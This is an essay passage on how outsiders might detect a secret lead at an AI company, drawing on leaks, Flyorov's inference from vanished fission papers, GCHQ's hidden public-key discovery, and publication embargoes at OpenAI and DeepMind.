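Still, the leak shows how hard it is to keep a strong model secret in these companies. Eight weeks earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three researchers it accused of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) adds that the case involved an outside AI evaluation organisation and that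 all three had recently posted about AI safety. Dismissals like these should make other employees more careful, yet more than two dozen sources still spoke to Axios.

If hundreds of employees knew their company was a year ahead, one of them would probably have said so, especially now that some states protect whistleblowers by law. The lack of such a claim is evidence against a widely known lead, but hardly any evidence against one known to only ten people. Security incidents have also exposed unreleased models without anyone choosing to leak them.

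### Papers that stop appearing

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to a discovery about uranium that he had helped make. He found no response, and the leading American and British physicists seemed to have stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Flyorov correctly concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

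His evidence was strong because fission had been one of the most active subjects in physics only two or three years earlier. The war had moved many physicists to other work, such as radar, but that could hardly explain why fission had vanished from journals that still covered other subjects.

However, Flyorov couldn't tell from the missing papers how far the work had got. When he wrote his letter, the Americans were still eight months away from their first controlled chain reaction. He also wasn't the Soviet Union's only source, since its spies had reported on the British bomb project in 1941.

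British intelligence kept a different secret for much longer. By 1970 James Ellis, who worked at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had realised that two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it. In 1977 three researchers in the United States independently invented essentially the same method, now called RSA. GCHQ didn't reveal its discovery until 1997.

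GCHQ therefore had a lead of about four years in what became one of the most important ideas in cryptography, and the public didn't learn of it for 24 years. Outsiders couldn't infer the discovery from GCHQ's silence, because an intelligence agency doesn't normally publish its research. The silence was equally likely with or without a discovery, a likelihood ratio of 1. The lead brought no decisive advantage. Computers of the time were too slow to make the method very useful, and academics and companies later built internet security on the version they had discovered independently.

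AI companies began more like the physicists, publishing regularly enough that outsiders could notice when they held back. But they have had commercial reasons to hold back. In March 2023, when OpenAI was ahead, its report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training methods, citing competition as well as safety. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. DeepMind wanted to stop competitors from benefiting from its research, although Google was then trying to catch up. If both leaders and followers publish less, a drop in publication barely helps to tell them apart.

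A single topic disappearing at one company while its rivals keep publishing on it would be closer to Flyorov's evidence, especially if the researchers who used to write about it still work there. With a six-month embargo, outsiders can't count a paper as missing until at least half a year after they would normally have expected it, and the frontier gains about seven ECI points in that time. The method also becomes less useful as secrecy becomes routine. Once a company stops publishing any of its methods, it is in GCHQ's position, and another missing paper reveals nothing.

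Secrecy can also drive away the people a company needs to stay ahead. DeepMind's hiring and retention worsened around the time it tightened its publication rules, according to Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made it less attractive to people who want to publish. Better offers elsewhere and the shift towards products probably mattered too. But if a company stops publishing to protect its lead and its researchers leave for rivals as a result, they take with them much of what the papers would have revealed.
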